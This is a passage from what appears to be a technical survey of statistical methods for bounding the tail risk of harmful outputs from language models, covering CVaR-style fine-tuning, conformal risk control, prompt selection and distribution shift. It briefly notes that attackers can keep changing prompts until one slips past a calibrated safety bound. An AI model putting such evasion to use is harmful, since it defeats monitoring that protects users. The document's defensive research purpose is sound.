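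*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way to train for the tail, developed by Chaudhary and colleagues. Their method averages the reward of the worst responses to each prompt, then maximises the mean of these averages over all prompts. If one prompt in a hundred always gets a response with a cost of 100 and the rest get harmless ones, this mean is equivalent to a cost of only 1. RAD pools the responses to all prompts, so its quantiles would show that 1% of responses have a cost of 100.

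### Bounds from held-out data

A training constraint alone gives no confidence bound on the finished model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds one by training under a pessimistic cost limit and then testing an upper confidence bound on the average cost. Other methods bound the tail without changing how the model is trained.

Quantile Risk Control (Snell et al.) applies confidence bands like those for simulated runs to a frozen model's losses on held-out inputs. The same band bounds every spectral measure. When a developer uses these bounds to choose among models, the measure used affects which model is chosen. In an image-recognition test, selecting for CVaR instead of the mean lowered the CVaR bound from 0.472 to 0.453 but raised the bound on the mean from 0.088 to 0.107.

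In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) apply these bounds to system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. They tested 20 candidate prompts on 3,500 user queries. A prompt passed if, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of responses had a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower. The prompt with the highest helpfulness score failed. With that prompt, the chatbot's response at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity told a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. With the best prompt that passed, the chatbot refused the same request.

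This limit allows 7.5% of responses to be toxic to any degree. The sample was also far too small for the limits in the running example. Even if a prompt had produced no response above some threshold, 3,500 queries with a correction for 20 candidates could establish a limit no stricter than about 1 in 580.

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a machine score to filter responses and bound the harm as rated by people. The system generates several responses to each prompt and discards those whose machine score is above a cut-off. If none remain, it declines to answer. People rate the responses to a sample of prompts in advance, and the method picks the highest cut-off at which an upper bound on the CVaR of the worst remaining rating meets the target. A poor machine score leads to more refusals but doesn't invalidate the bound.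 Chen, Shen and colleagues claim a guarantee for finite samples in the introduction, but their theorem holds only as the number of rated prompts grows without limit.

That gap matters in small samples. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* tested the method with 200 calibration losses on two image tasks and one text-classification task, and the method met its CVaR target in only about 84% of trials. The paper's own method, which has a finite-sample guarantee, met the target in 92.5% to 95.9% of trials. It uses the fact that n calibration losses divide the scale into n + 1 intervals, and every way of distributing m future losses among those intervals is equally likely (barring ties). The chance that no future loss exceeds the highest calibration loss is therefore n/(n + m). After a test with 3,500 queries, a service that handles a million more has a 99.7% chance of producing at least one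 response worse than any in the test.

### When the inputs change

All these bounds hold only if the held-out inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. They limit risk across the whole population of queries, so a person with unusual questions may face a much higher risk. They also apply only to the model and settings the developer tested.

Zollo and colleagues extend their method to a known change in the queries. A classifier estimates how much more common each test query is in the new setting, and the method keeps a random subset of the test data that resembles the new queries. It then widens the bound to allow for the classifier's errors. The developer needs a sample of the new queries but no scores for the responses to them. In an experiment, the original data came from ordinary conversations and the new queries from people trying to provoke harmful answers. The uncorrected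 bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the actual value of 0.00083. The corrected bound was 0.01541, which held but was almost 19 times the actual value.

This kind of correction is much harder for the tail. If some queries are 100 times as common in the new setting, the method keeps only about 1% of the test data, or 400 of 40,000 responses. It also assumes that the response to a given query has the same loss in both settings, and can't represent queries that never occur in the original data.

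Changes that seem minor can also break a guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a system answers only when its confidence is high enough to keep the risk of error below 10%. Switching to a prompt template for step-by-step reasoning raised the risk to 20.3%. Recalibrating on data from the new template lowered it to 6.7%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that a fixed calibration missed its target in 14 of 16 transfers to another dataset. Both papers limit the average loss, which is easier to estimate than the tail.

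Recalibration helps only if the developer can sample the new inputs. An attacker can keep changing prompts until one works, so data collected before the attack may not represent those prompts. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how any useful bound could hold for an arbitrary change in the inputs when no data are available.
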